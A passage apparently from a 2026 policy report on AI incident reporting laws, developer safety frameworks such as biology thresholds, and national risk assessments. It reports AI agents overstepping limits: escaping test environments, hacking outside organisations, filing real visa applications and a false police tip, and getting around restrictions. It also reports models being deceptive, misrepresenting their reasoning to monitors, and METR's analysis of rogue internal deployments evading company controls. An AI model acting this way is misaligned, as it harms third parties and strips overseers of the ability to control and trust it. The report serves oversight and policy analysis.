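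Of the behaviors Anthropic disclosed, the use of link shorteners comes closest to California's deception trigger, because the model got around a limit in a tool its developer had given it. This deceived Anthropic only if the model was hiding something rather than just making an awkward tool work, and Anthropic would have to report it only if it also showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Anthropic considers all the October cases much less severe than the hacking incidents it had reported in July and September.

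The tip also shows a weakness in the deadlines. A company with poor monitoring can meet every one and still report an incident months after it happened. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), Anthropic detected the tip in late September and told the police on October 7, 81 days after the model sent it. The police called the delay unacceptable. Most of the delay came before anyone at Anthropic knew about the tip, and California's 15 days start only when the developer discovers an incident. If the tip had qualified, Anthropic could have had until October to report it. A 72-hour limit that started at detection would have run out by October 3 at the latest, but it would not have made Anthropic notice the tip any sooner.

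The false tip was one of several similar events. Another Claude model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed one incomplete visa application in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them. Anthropic attributes most of the behaviors it disclosed to "persistence", a tendency to work around an obstacle instead of stopping. As with the failed hacking attempts in Canada, a more skilled model with the same tendency could do real damage. None of the state or EU laws would have required Anthropic to report this pattern, and the public knows about it because the company chose to publish it.

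### What the White House added in October

The White House's new AI task force responded to the disclosure the same day, saying that developers must disclose incidents involving their models immediately and repair any harm, according to *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). The task force called this a national security obligation, not a voluntary step. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that the statement gave no penalties or means of enforcement. Fischer and Presta note that no federal law clearly requires companies to report breakouts, so it is uncertain what would happen to a company that refused.

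About a week later, three federal agencies published voluntary guidance that defines incidents more broadly than any of the laws. A "control incident" occurs when an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set or the operator's ability to oversee it. The event counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. The guidance excludes cases caused mainly by an attacker, for instance by hiding instructions in a web page. It also defines a "control near miss" as an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident, and sets up channels for sharing reports of both with the agencies.

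Hoefer thinks the visa applications closely resemble a control incident, because the model was told to stay in a practice environment and left it. The Philadelphia tip is a less clear case, because Anthropic's instructions had not forbidden the use of forms. If a model did the same thing now, the company would probably have to report it under the task force's statement, and could report it under the guidance as an incident or a near miss. Of the federal and state tests, the voluntary definition is more useful for early warning, but companies can legally ignore it.

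### A disputed report in Europe

The EU has gone further than the American states in following up on an incident. In July 2026, OpenAI's escaped models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI informed the European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the rules for general-purpose models.

Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the incident. Nobody died, no critical infrastructure failed, and it is debatable whether the damage to property was serious, so Fischer and Presta think the definition arguably excludes the case. Commission guidelines treat cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but they are not binding. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. If this is right, a company could have to report one escape but not the next,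 even if the same weakness caused both.

A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI did not file a formal report on another security incident, known as RubyGems. The AI Office already knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* notes that the law is unclear about how severe an incident must be to require a report. Informal contact like this may give officials the facts they need, but it leaves other companies unsure when they must file.

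In October, the Commission began investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organizations, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and used its new powers to send formal requests for information. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that the first requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether models run in environments they can't break out of. It is not yet clear whether the investigation will make the companies' tests safer.

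Testing raises another problem because someone other than the developer may run the test. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during a test by an outside lab, and Google waited nearly two months to tell the public. Schwab and colleagues write that the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by AI agents across ten of its own test runs. SB 53 requires frontier developers, but not outside testers, to report incidents, and a developer may not learn of one until the tester passes it on.

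These laws also don't ensure that an organization finds out promptly when an AI agent has hacked it. After an OpenAI agent breached a statistics portal for Australia's public health insurance system, the company waited a month and then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologized and said it should have shared its early findings before completing its investigation.

### What happens after a company files a report

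In California, developers report incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) through a secure online portal. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* explains that members of the public can use the portal too, so an outside researcher can report an incident that a company has missed or kept quiet. Cal OES must review developers' reports but can choose which reports from the public to review.

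A developer's report must give the date of the incident, explain why it qualifies, describe it briefly in plain language and state whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. This would tell officials that something serious had happened, but not necessarily why. The voluntary federal guidance goes much further. It recommends that companies keep logs that can't be secretly altered, reconstruct what the agents did, look for the underlying cause and strengthen their controls before restarting the system.

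Large frontier developers must also use the portal to send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months. For distant dangers, these summaries could be more useful than the incident reports, because a company may conclude that a model could escape its control long before one does. California exempts both the summaries and the incident reports from its public records law.

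The public will instead get an annual summary of the incidents the office has reviewed. The first is due to the legislature on January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The summary must combine the incidents, remove identifying details, and leave out anything that would endanger trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

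So few companies train frontier models that the office may struggle to do this and still say anything useful. If it describes a single incident in detail, readers may guess which company was responsible. If it gives only a total, engineers at other companies can't check their own systems for the same fault. The summary is also slow, since an incident that the office reviews in mid-January 2027 would not appear until January 2028. Even a monthly bulletin might barely have reached TWA's pilots before the 1974 crash.

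The first summary could also contain few incidents or none. If it contains none, legislators might conclude that frontier AI had a safe year. But agents hacked several organizations in 2026, and those hacks did not clearly meet the law's definition of an incident. The number will be easier to interpret if the office also explains which well-known incidents the law did not cover.

New York's new AI oversight office will also publish annual reports. The AI Act requires officials to protect confidential information in companies' reports and does not require the AI Office to publish those reports. For high-risk systems, the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the reports as an early warning system that lets authorities spot harmful patterns. Other developers would depend on the authorities to warn them, because only the authorities would see those patterns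 directly.

Regulators can therefore learn much more from the reports than anyone else. They may also collect the same facts several times, since a large developer could have to notify three states, the White House and the EU about one event. California's law offers a partial solution. The state's Office of Emergency Services can let a company follow a federal reporting standard instead of California's if the federal one is at least substantially equivalent. Whether the White House's process becomes such a standard depends partly on whether it gets a clear definition and deadline.

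### Penalties, confidentiality and candor

In a useful report, a company admits what failed, when it found out and which safeguards fell short. Hoefer points out that these details could also help someone sue or prosecute the company. The US Federal Trade Commission has already subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. Because of this legal risk, a company's lawyers may well advise its engineers to write less in their reports.

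*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* looks at how nine safety-critical industries have designed incident reporting and considers which designs might suit AI. It treats three decisions as separate: who receives a report, whether reporting is compulsory, and whether the reporter stays anonymous. A government that wants both accountability and candor can therefore use more than one system. For example, it might fine companies that hide deaths and run a confidential, voluntary channel for reporting near misses.

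Aviation works roughly this way, with confidential reports to NASA. Confidentiality there protects individual pilots, but an AI developer's report concerns the company itself, and removing employees' names would not hide which company built the model. Protection from penalties may therefore matter more to AI companies than anonymity does.

Governments have begun to offer some protection to companies that report incidents. Under the Commission's reporting template for general-purpose models, filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* describes the White House task force urging agencies to limit regulatory liability for AI companies that report critical incidents. That could encourage companies to be candid with federal agencies, but it would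 not stop a state attorney general or an injured person from suing. If the protection became too broad, a company could escape the consequences of its carelessness by reporting promptly.

Most countries have not yet made these choices. Schwab and colleagues studied rules on risk assessment, testing, prohibited uses and incident reporting in 20 "middle powers", including the EU. They define middle powers as jurisdictions that influence how people use AI but have no frontier developer of their own. Sixteen of the 20 had provisions in at least three of these areas, but only 22% of all the provisions were in binding law. A World Internet Conference report likewise found that few countries have stable incident reporting.

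Where middle powers do require reports, they mostly use channels built for other purposes, such as the supervision of banks or online platforms. The duty then falls on the company using the AI system. A bank might report that its chatbot gave customers harmful advice, but without access to the developer's tests, it may not know whether the model was at fault. Confidentiality rules written for banking might also keep the report from reaching an agency that sees similar failures in hospitals.

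The developer has the evidence that would connect these cases, but few of these governments outside the EU can demand it. Fining the local bank would encourage it to report, and perhaps to choose its chatbot more carefully, but would give the developer no new reason to be candid. Schwab and colleagues also found that almost none of the bodies these governments have set up to evaluate AI can act on their findings. Even a frank report may therefore reach officials who can do little more than pass it on.

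## How do AI companies assess remote dangers, and do the findings change what they do?

A developer can test an AI model for dangerous abilities before anyone has used them, whereas incident reports come only after something has gone wrong. Frontier developers do this testing under safety frameworks, their published policies on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find any.

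### From a named harm to a decision

The frameworks differ in detail, but most follow the same steps:

1. The company names a harm, such as a biological attack that kills thousands of people.
2. It sets a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a model could make that harm much more likely.
3. It tests new models for that ability, often with the safeguards switched off, so that a model's refusals don't hide what it can do.
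4. If a model reaches the threshold, the company adds stronger safeguards or stops.
5. The company decides whether to release the model, and to whom.

A company that sets its threshold early does so before it has a finished product or knows what a delay would cost. The framework also requires someone to consider remote dangers before every major release.

A simple formula shows what the steps are meant to control:

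*added attacks = attempts × extra chance of success with an unprotected model × share of attempts that get past the safeguards*

Suppose that 1,000 people a year try to misuse a model, that the unprotected model would raise each person's chance of success by one in 10,000, and that 5% of attempts get past the safeguards. The model then adds an average of 0.005 attacks a year, or one every 200 years. If the next model raises the chance of success by ten times as much, the safeguards can let through only 0.5% of attempts to keep the risk the same. Capability tests measure only how much the unprotected model raises the chance of success, and nobody has a good estimate of how many people will try to misuse it.

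### Anthropic's biology thresholds

Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

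Anthropic first turned on its stronger protections against such weapons in 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic describes this as a precaution. It had not shown that the model was dangerous, but the test results had improved too much to rule that out.

Version 3.0 of the policy, which Anthropic adopted in February 2026, relies less on a yes-or-no answer at each threshold and more on an overall judgment of risk, according to *Section 2* of online notes by hugobowne. Version 3.3 then changed the definition of the CB-2 threshold. The old text concerned help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing, according to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' policies. Under the new text, a model meets the threshold only if it can stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon.

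Anthropic called the change a clarification. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called it a weakening because the new threshold is strictly harder to reach. He also doubts that a shortage of top specialists is the only obstacle that matters.

The wording soon made a practical difference. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 a few weeks later, it judged that the model fell short of CB-2 but said this was "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. That comes close to how CB-2 was described in the spring, so the model might have crossed the threshold under the old wording.

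A company can have good reasons to revise a threshold, since it wrote the first version before it knew what the models would be like. But if it makes the change just as its models approach the threshold, outsiders can't easily tell whether the revision is an improvement or an excuse. Anthropic could have reduced this doubt by reporting its verdict under both the old and new wording.

Anthropic has reached the same verdict on each of its most capable models since then:

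| Model | Release in 2026 | Anthropic's view of whether it reached CB-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | June | No, but much less clearly than earlier models |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 1 | No, "with some uncertainty" |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 22 | No, because it differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and shared several of its weaknesses |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | November 9 | No, because it still made pervasive errors of judgment |

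Anthropic's *System Card* for Opus 5.5 (2026) relies heavily on a comparison with an earlier model, Mythos 5.1. Anthropic had judged that certain weaknesses kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2, and Opus 5.5 had not improved on several of them. Anthropic did treat Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1, and released it with the same expanded biological safeguards as its recent general-release models.

Comparing each model with the previous one is reasonable for a single release but can mislead over several. If each of five successive models is 20% more capable than the one before, every step looks modest, yet the fifth is about two and a half times as capable as the model that preceded the first.

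### What the experts did with Mythos 5.2

Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 by having specialists use it to work on difficult research problems in two scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and the other about rare-earth elements. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main results. Of the 32 participants, 27 said that they could not have completed the task in 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without it would have taken 15 working days. The equivalent figure for Opus 5.5, released seven weeks earlier, was 8.4 days.

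By that measure, the model's help had grown by almost 80%. But no report from this model or any earlier one had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mythos 5.2 searched the literature and analyzed data well, but it overestimated the originality of small changes to existing work and cited papers that had little to do with the problem.

Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 did not reach CB-2, but he criticizes Anthropic for not explaining what result would have changed its conclusion. A reader can't tell whether 30 working days, a feasibility score of 6, or both would have been enough. He also doubts that this method would catch a sudden jump in capability in advance. The models fall short because of particular weaknesses, and someone may find a way to overcome them all at once, perhaps after a model's release.

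In its discussion of misalignment, where a model pursues goals its developer did not intend, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models' abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as the models grow. A threshold works best as a warning if worrying results appear before the dangerous ability does. If the ability appears all at once, the company may see an ordinary result for one model and a dangerous one for the next, which it has already trained and may already be using.

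The tests also need updating. In an outside review of the Mythos 5.1 decision, MCNAIR points out that Anthropic relies on exercises with human participants to judge CB-2 and had last introduced an automated test for this threshold in May. Exercises with people can reveal poor judgment that an automated test would miss. But they are slow, and 16 participants per scenario is a small group for judging a rare ability.

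### A laboratory trial with novices

CB-1 concerns people with much less training, and the best public evidence about them comes from a randomized trial. AI models had outscored experts on written biology tests, but laboratory work also takes manual skill that is hard to learn from text. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) therefore had 153 novices attempt a set of tasks in a real laboratory. Some could use AI models from mid-2025, while the others relied on the internet.

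The models made no significant difference to whether people completed the core tasks. About 5.2% of the group with AI completed them, versus 6.6% of the group without it, or roughly four people versus five. The researchers registered their analysis plan before they knew who was in which group, so they could not choose a method to suit the result.

But so few people finished that only a very large effect would have shown up. The group with AI did slightly better on most of the tasks. When the researchers pooled the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. So the models might have slightly reduced a novice's chances or more than doubled them.

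The trial suggests that Anthropic's precaution with Opus 4 in 2025 came before AI could help a novice much in the laboratory. That doesn't make the precaution a mistake, since the company couldn't have known the result and early safeguards do more good than late ones. The trial also can't show what a novice could do with the models of late 2026. Companies had replaced the models it tested by the time the results came out, and Anthropic released Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 within seven weeks of each other, which is much less time than a careful trial with people takes.

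### What the biology findings changed

The CB-1 finding affects who can use which version of Anthropic's model. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that anyone can use Fable, which has strong protections in biology and cybersecurity. Organizations doing biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos, which has fewer. The company therefore gives up some business and makes some legitimate researchers go through checks to guard against an attack that has not happened.

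Safeguards against dangerous biology requests can also block harmless ones. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic made Fable 5 block about 85% fewer biology requests, because many of the blocked requests were harmless, while still barring risky work in fields such as virology. If the filters had been stopping 1,000 requests a day, they would now stop about 150. Whether this made an attack more likely depends on how many of the other 850 were dangerous, which outsiders can't tell from the total.

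A company's safeguards can also change after it publishes its test results. SecureBio, an organization that works on biological risks, has begun repeatedly testing models on 542 questions that experts sorted by danger. Its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) covers models from ten developers between October 6 and November 5. Most models' scores barely changed, but the share of harmless questions that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%. A regulator who read only that model's system card would not know about the change.

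Besides using filters, companies can block users. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that the company blocked scientists who had used its models in ways that could support weapons development. The case suggests that attempts by trained people are already a concern, which a trial with novices can't address. It is weaker evidence about how well the safeguards work, because Anthropic can count only the misuse it notices.

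### METR's examination of four companies

System cards focus on models that are about to be released. But companies use their best models internally first, often for months, and some of those models write code and run experiments with little supervision. A model that acted against its developer's wishes could do damage long before the company had to decide whether to release it.

METR, the nonprofit behind the time-horizon chart, examined this danger in a pilot project with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, covers February 16 to March 16. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts. The companies also shared private information about how they used and monitored these models.

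METR organized its findings as a detective might:

- Means: what harmful actions could the agents carry out?
- Motive: why might they try?
- Opportunity: would the company's monitoring and security leave them room to do it?

METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had what they needed to start a small "rogue deployment", the term its *Progress Report* (2026) uses for a group of agents that run on their own without people knowing. METR did not think the agents could have kept such a deployment going against a serious effort to stop it.

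METR found that agents could have started a rogue deployment, but did not report that any had. The danger would be much smaller if agents had the ability but no tendency to misbehave, or the tendency but no way around the company's controls. If agents become more skilled while the monitoring stays the same, a small rogue deployment could become hard to shut down.

Companies have since seen milder versions of this behavior. While monitoring internal use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found cases in which the model got around restrictions to finish a user's task. These made up less than 0.01% of monitored outputs, and Anthropic found no sign that the model was pursuing a goal of its own. A rate that low can still matter when a company uses agents heavily, since 0.01% of ten million outputs would be 1,000.

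Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misalignment from "very low" to "low" after companies disclosed the summer's hacking incidents. Those incidents had changed its judgment about a much larger danger that had not occurred. But Anthropic still released Mythos 5.1, and because it gave no probability, it is hard to know how much more worried the company had become.

### Why METR assessed companies instead of models

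The danger METR studied depends on the company as much as on the model. The same model could be fairly safe in a company that limits its access and reads its logs, and dangerous in one that lets it change important software unsupervised. A test of the model alone would give both companies the same result. A company can also change how it uses a model at any time, without a release that would prompt a new assessment.

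METR therefore plans to repeat the exercise periodically, but the risks can change between assessments. Its assessment covered February and March, and by July OpenAI models had broken out of a test and into Hugging Face. Anthropic now produces both a system card for each major model and regular risk reports that cover its models together, including some it has not released.

METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies could then approve which non-public evidence METR published. METR states that it left out nothing important to its conclusions, except where it indicates otherwise in the report. Readers have to trust METR on this, but if the statement is true, no company quietly removed evidence that supported a different conclusion.

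The companies would probably not have let outsiders read their models' raw reasoning without a veto over the release of their secrets. They also took part voluntarily, so a company that disliked the findings could decline next time. METR needs the companies it assesses to keep inviting it, and it acknowledges that AI companies give it free use of their models for its research. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, from the advocacy group Secure AI Now, argues that Congress should make outside assessments compulsory, which would remove the need for an invitation.

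### A model that OpenAI did not release

In the clearest recent case of a test stopping a release, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. Reuters reported the decision that September in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. According to The Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorized to do.

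This was full uptake, because the company gave up a planned launch of a nearly finished product over its behavior in tests. The case shows that internal assessors can win an argument with the people who want to sell the model. We can't infer from it how often they win, because the public is much less likely to hear when a company releases a model despite its assessors' doubts.

The decision's effect on safety is less clear. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so customers waited only weeks for a replacement. The short delay did a lot of good if OpenAI found and corrected the cause of GPT-6.1's deception. But if it trained the next model until the bad behavior no longer appeared in tests, that model may just have become better at passing them. Shelving a release also doesn't prevent a company from using the model internally, where METR found the danger of rogue deployments.

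### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic acted at an earlier stage. On November 30, 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Pretraining is the first and usually most expensive stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text and other data. Amodei said Anthropic would use the time to improve security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision.

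Delaying training can protect against dangers that delaying release can't, because once a model exists, someone can steal it and employees can start relying on it. If Anthropic's security is better in January than it was in November, the new model will be better protected from its first day.

In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026), the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of the delay. A small figure is plausible because Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research and can use what it learns when training begins, and its competitors have not stopped.

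The estimate doesn't refute Anthropic's reasons, because the company did not say it was trying to delay dangerous capabilities worldwide. Two or three days would do little to help society prepare, but six weeks of security work could be very valuable if it prevented a theft. To judge that, outsiders would need to know which protections Anthropic had in January only because of those six weeks, and whether it would have waited longer if the work had not been finished.

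Amodei announced two other measures that may matter more. Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. It will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. The company describes the wait as an experiment. Two weeks may be enough to notice obvious misbehavior but not behavior that appears once in a million tasks.

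### Companies as judges of their own models

In all these cases, the company wrote the rules, ran most of the tests and interpreted the results, and it stood to lose money if it decided against a release. Outside testers reduce this problem only a little. METR (2026) had ten business days to test Opus 5.5 before its release, using the same kind of remote connection as customers. It studied whether the model would speed up AI research, but did not assess biological dangers or hidden goals. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, although METR approved the final text. METR also said that it was not checking whether Anthropic had complied with its own thresholds.

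Anthropic's threshold for AI research still leaves a lot of room for judgment. In September the company said its measures did not show AI causing a sustained doubling in the pace of its development. Lifland and colleagues used METR's November report on Anthropic to calculate that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. The same calculation across METR's full range gives factors from 1.2 to 2.6.

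The best estimate is therefore below two, but the range extends well above it. Anthropic had added safeguards to Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model was dangerous. By that standard, it should arguably have treated Mythos 5.2 as having crossed the research threshold, but it decided that the model had not. Mowshowitz accepted the company's verdict on biology but strongly objected to this one.

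*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article published on November 24, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at the two companies. The sources said that many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely, and that these models had been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some employees thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted companies to stop training new models. Employees who knew what a release would involve feared that executives would put profits first.

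The sources were anonymous, and alarmed employees have more reason to talk to a reporter than their colleagues do. "Many employees" could mean a small minority of the thousands who work at the two companies. But the sources have seen models that outsiders can't test, and many of them presumably have a financial stake in the companies they criticized. Their account also partly fits the public record, since unreleased models carried out the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI had already shelved one model.

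According to Mills's sources, the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Anthropic had reported a milder finding, that Mythos 5.1 was unusually good at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning. The company took this as weak evidence that the model might be harder to monitor. If a model can detect that it is being tested and behaves better as a result, even an honest company under no commercial pressure could approve it by mistake.

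OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and cited a delay in pretraining. The shelved model and the postponed training run partly support these statements. Still, each company can relax its own requirements later, as Mowshowitz believes Anthropic did with CB-2. Anthropic also now answers to shareholders, after listing on Nasdaq.

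Employees at both companies are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use. That would keep a dangerous model away from criminals, but, as Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Most testing now happens when a company is deciding whether to release a model, which is also when the public gets a system card. Without that decision, outsiders would depend on periodic assessments like METR's, which the companies can refuse.

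## How do governments and international panels assess remote AI dangers?

A government has to weigh AI against floods, pandemics and wars, while a company testing its own model mainly has to decide whether to release it. Governments also usually have less access to the models. Officials designed national risk assessments for emergencies that countries have mostly seen before, so these assessments are poorly suited to AI. Some governments have therefore started testing models themselves, and many rely on panels of scientists to summarize the evidence.

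### How the UK scores a national risk

The UK's National Risk Register is the public version of an internal government assessment. The latest edition, the UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), came out in July and covers 95 risks. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) explains how officials score them:

1. They describe a reasonable worst case, meaning the worst plausible version of an event after they exclude highly unlikely extremes. For river flooding, this is a two-week flood in a large urban area that cuts off electricity and telecommunications for several weeks.
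2. They estimate how likely that scenario is. The period is five years for accidents and natural hazards but two years for malicious acts, because malicious threats can change much more quickly.
3. They rate the harm from 1 (minor) to 5 (catastrophic), based on the most severe consequences across seven dimensions, such as human welfare, the economy and security.
4. Experts from industry, charities and universities challenge the results.

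Likelihood is also scored from 1 to 5. A chance below 0.2% scores 1, 0.2% to 1% scores 2, 1% to 5% scores 3, 5% to 25% scores 4, and anything higher scores 5. A pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen scores 5 for impact and 4 for likelihood.

This scoring works well for comparing a heatwave with a power cut, but it is too coarse for the most remote dangers. A chance of one in 600 and one in a million both score 1 for likelihood, and a disaster that kills many thousands of people and one that kills everyone would both score 5 for impact.

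The UK's National Risk Register includes events that have never happened, such as an outbreak of an unknown pathogen or a nuclear miscalculation between other countries. Past pandemics suggest how quickly an unknown pathogen might spread and what hospitals would need. Real events prompted several of the changes in the 2026 edition. The government added a "digital resilience failure" after the global IT outage of July 2024, revised its power cut scenario after Spain and Portugal lost electricity in 2025, and added a cyberattack on water infrastructure after reports of attacks on the sector. In the water scenario, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*, malware leaves a water company unable to control its systems, and recovery could take several months.

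### Why AI has no score of its own

The government treats AI, like climate change, as a chronic risk, meaning a long-term problem that gradually erodes the economy, security or way of life. Chronic risks get no likelihood or impact score. Instead, officials must consider how each one could worsen the emergencies in the register. The register therefore describes AI as making cyberattacks faster and easier to launch.

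Climate change is a chronic risk too, but the sudden disasters it causes, such as floods and heatwaves, have their own entries in the register. The equivalent for AI would be an emergency in which a system escapes its developers' control. In February 2026, the government was asked in a parliamentary question whether the next edition would include one. Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, did not commit to it in his written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (Jarvis, 2026), but said that the government kept all risks under review and already covered AI as a chronic risk. The guide to the July edition describes many new entries, but none for loss of control.

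The UK government covers 26 chronic risks in a separate document, the *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025. The government decided that probabilities were a poor way to assess the impact of such risks. It reviewed the literature, held workshops on possible futures and mapped how the risks affect one another. The chapter on AI covers biased decisions, job losses, fraud, disinformation, cyberattacks and the design of biological weapons, but not loss of control.

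Other parts of the British state have taken that danger more seriously. In a 2023 paper on frontier AI, the UK government found too little evidence to rule out an existential threat, though it added that many experts thought such a threat highly unlikely. The House of Lords Library quotes a more recent warning from the head of MI5, the domestic security service, about autonomous AI systems that might evade human control. Neither statement appears in the register or the chronic risks document.

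If officials wanted to score an AI catastrophe, they would have to choose a forecast. LEAP's experts gave a 0.3% chance that AI would kill over 10% of humanity by 2030, which would score 2. The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues gave a 21.5% chance of a much broader category of catastrophe, which would score 4, the same as a pandemic. Officials would also have to decide whether a model that escapes and hacks a hospital is an accident or an attack, because accidents are scored over five years and attacks over two. If the event had a steady 1.5% chance each year, it would score 4 as an accident, with about a 7% chance over five years, and 3 as an attack, with about a 3% chance over two.

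The hardest step would be defining the reasonable worst case, because experts disagree about whether an AI catastrophe is plausible enough to include or too extreme to plan for. With flooding, by comparison, officials can agree to exclude a flood that covers all of England.

Governments can use scenarios to assess risks without scoring them. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), which is explicitly not a statement of policy, gives policymakers several possible futures against which to test their plans. Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026) reports that there are five, ranging from slower progress than expected to a takeoff that brings strong economic growth, widespread job losses and "severe risks". A policy that works in all five is a safer choice than one that works only if progress is slow, but a department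 short of money may still want to know how likely the worst scenario is.

### The American assessment of global catastrophes

The US Congress asked for something more ambitious. Its Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 requires the homeland security secretary and the head of FEMA, the federal emergency agency, to coordinate an assessment of catastrophic and existential risks over the next 30 years. A research center run by the think tank RAND did the work. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, examined six dangers, including these four:

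| Danger | Likelihood | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Supervolcano | One supereruption about every 15,000 years | Geological records, with gaps |
| Asteroid or comet about 3 km across | One about every 10 million years | Geological records and observations of space |
| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century range from negligible to over 80% | Good on the direct effects of the weapons, weaker on indirect ones |
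| AI | Deeply uncertain | Little data and little rigorous modeling |

The supervolcano figure implies a chance of about 0.2% over the 30 years Congress asked about. Willis and colleagues gave no figure for AI. They argue that formally asking experts for probabilities would probably not help much when a danger is entirely new, and they would have little confidence in the answers. They also think a single scale would hide more than it revealed, because an asteroid strike and an AI disaster come about in such different ways.

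Governments and international panels describe how each danger could unfold and what it could do to human lives, ecosystems, social stability and people's capabilities. These descriptions help officials find places to intervene. If a disaster requires a company to give an AI system control of critical infrastructure, for instance, a government can work on that step without knowing the probability of the whole chain of events.

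Karger, the forecasting researcher, has similar doubts but publishes his estimates anyway. A description of how AI could cause harm is more useful than an estimate for designing a safeguard, but it does little to help Congress decide whether to spend $10 million or $10 billion on that safeguard.

A reader could also take the missing number as a sign that the danger is small. In a footnote, Willis and colleagues warn against the related error of assuming that an event is unlikely because confidence in the estimate is low. Officials who don't read the footnote may still rank a danger with no number below one with a small number.

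The assessment lists several ways to make an AI catastrophe less likely, including human oversight of high-stakes decisions, the ability to roll back a harmful system, and a pause in development until safety protocols exist. Under response and recovery, however, it marks AI as "not applicable" because the possible disasters are so uncertain. That leaves FEMA, whose main job is responding to disasters, with little to do about AI specifically. The entry seems too pessimistic, because Willis and colleagues conclude that AI could amplify pandemics and nuclear war, and emergency agencies can prepare for those whether or not AI is involved. They also recommend measures that would help in many kinds of disaster, such as stronger civil defense.

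### Governments that test models themselves

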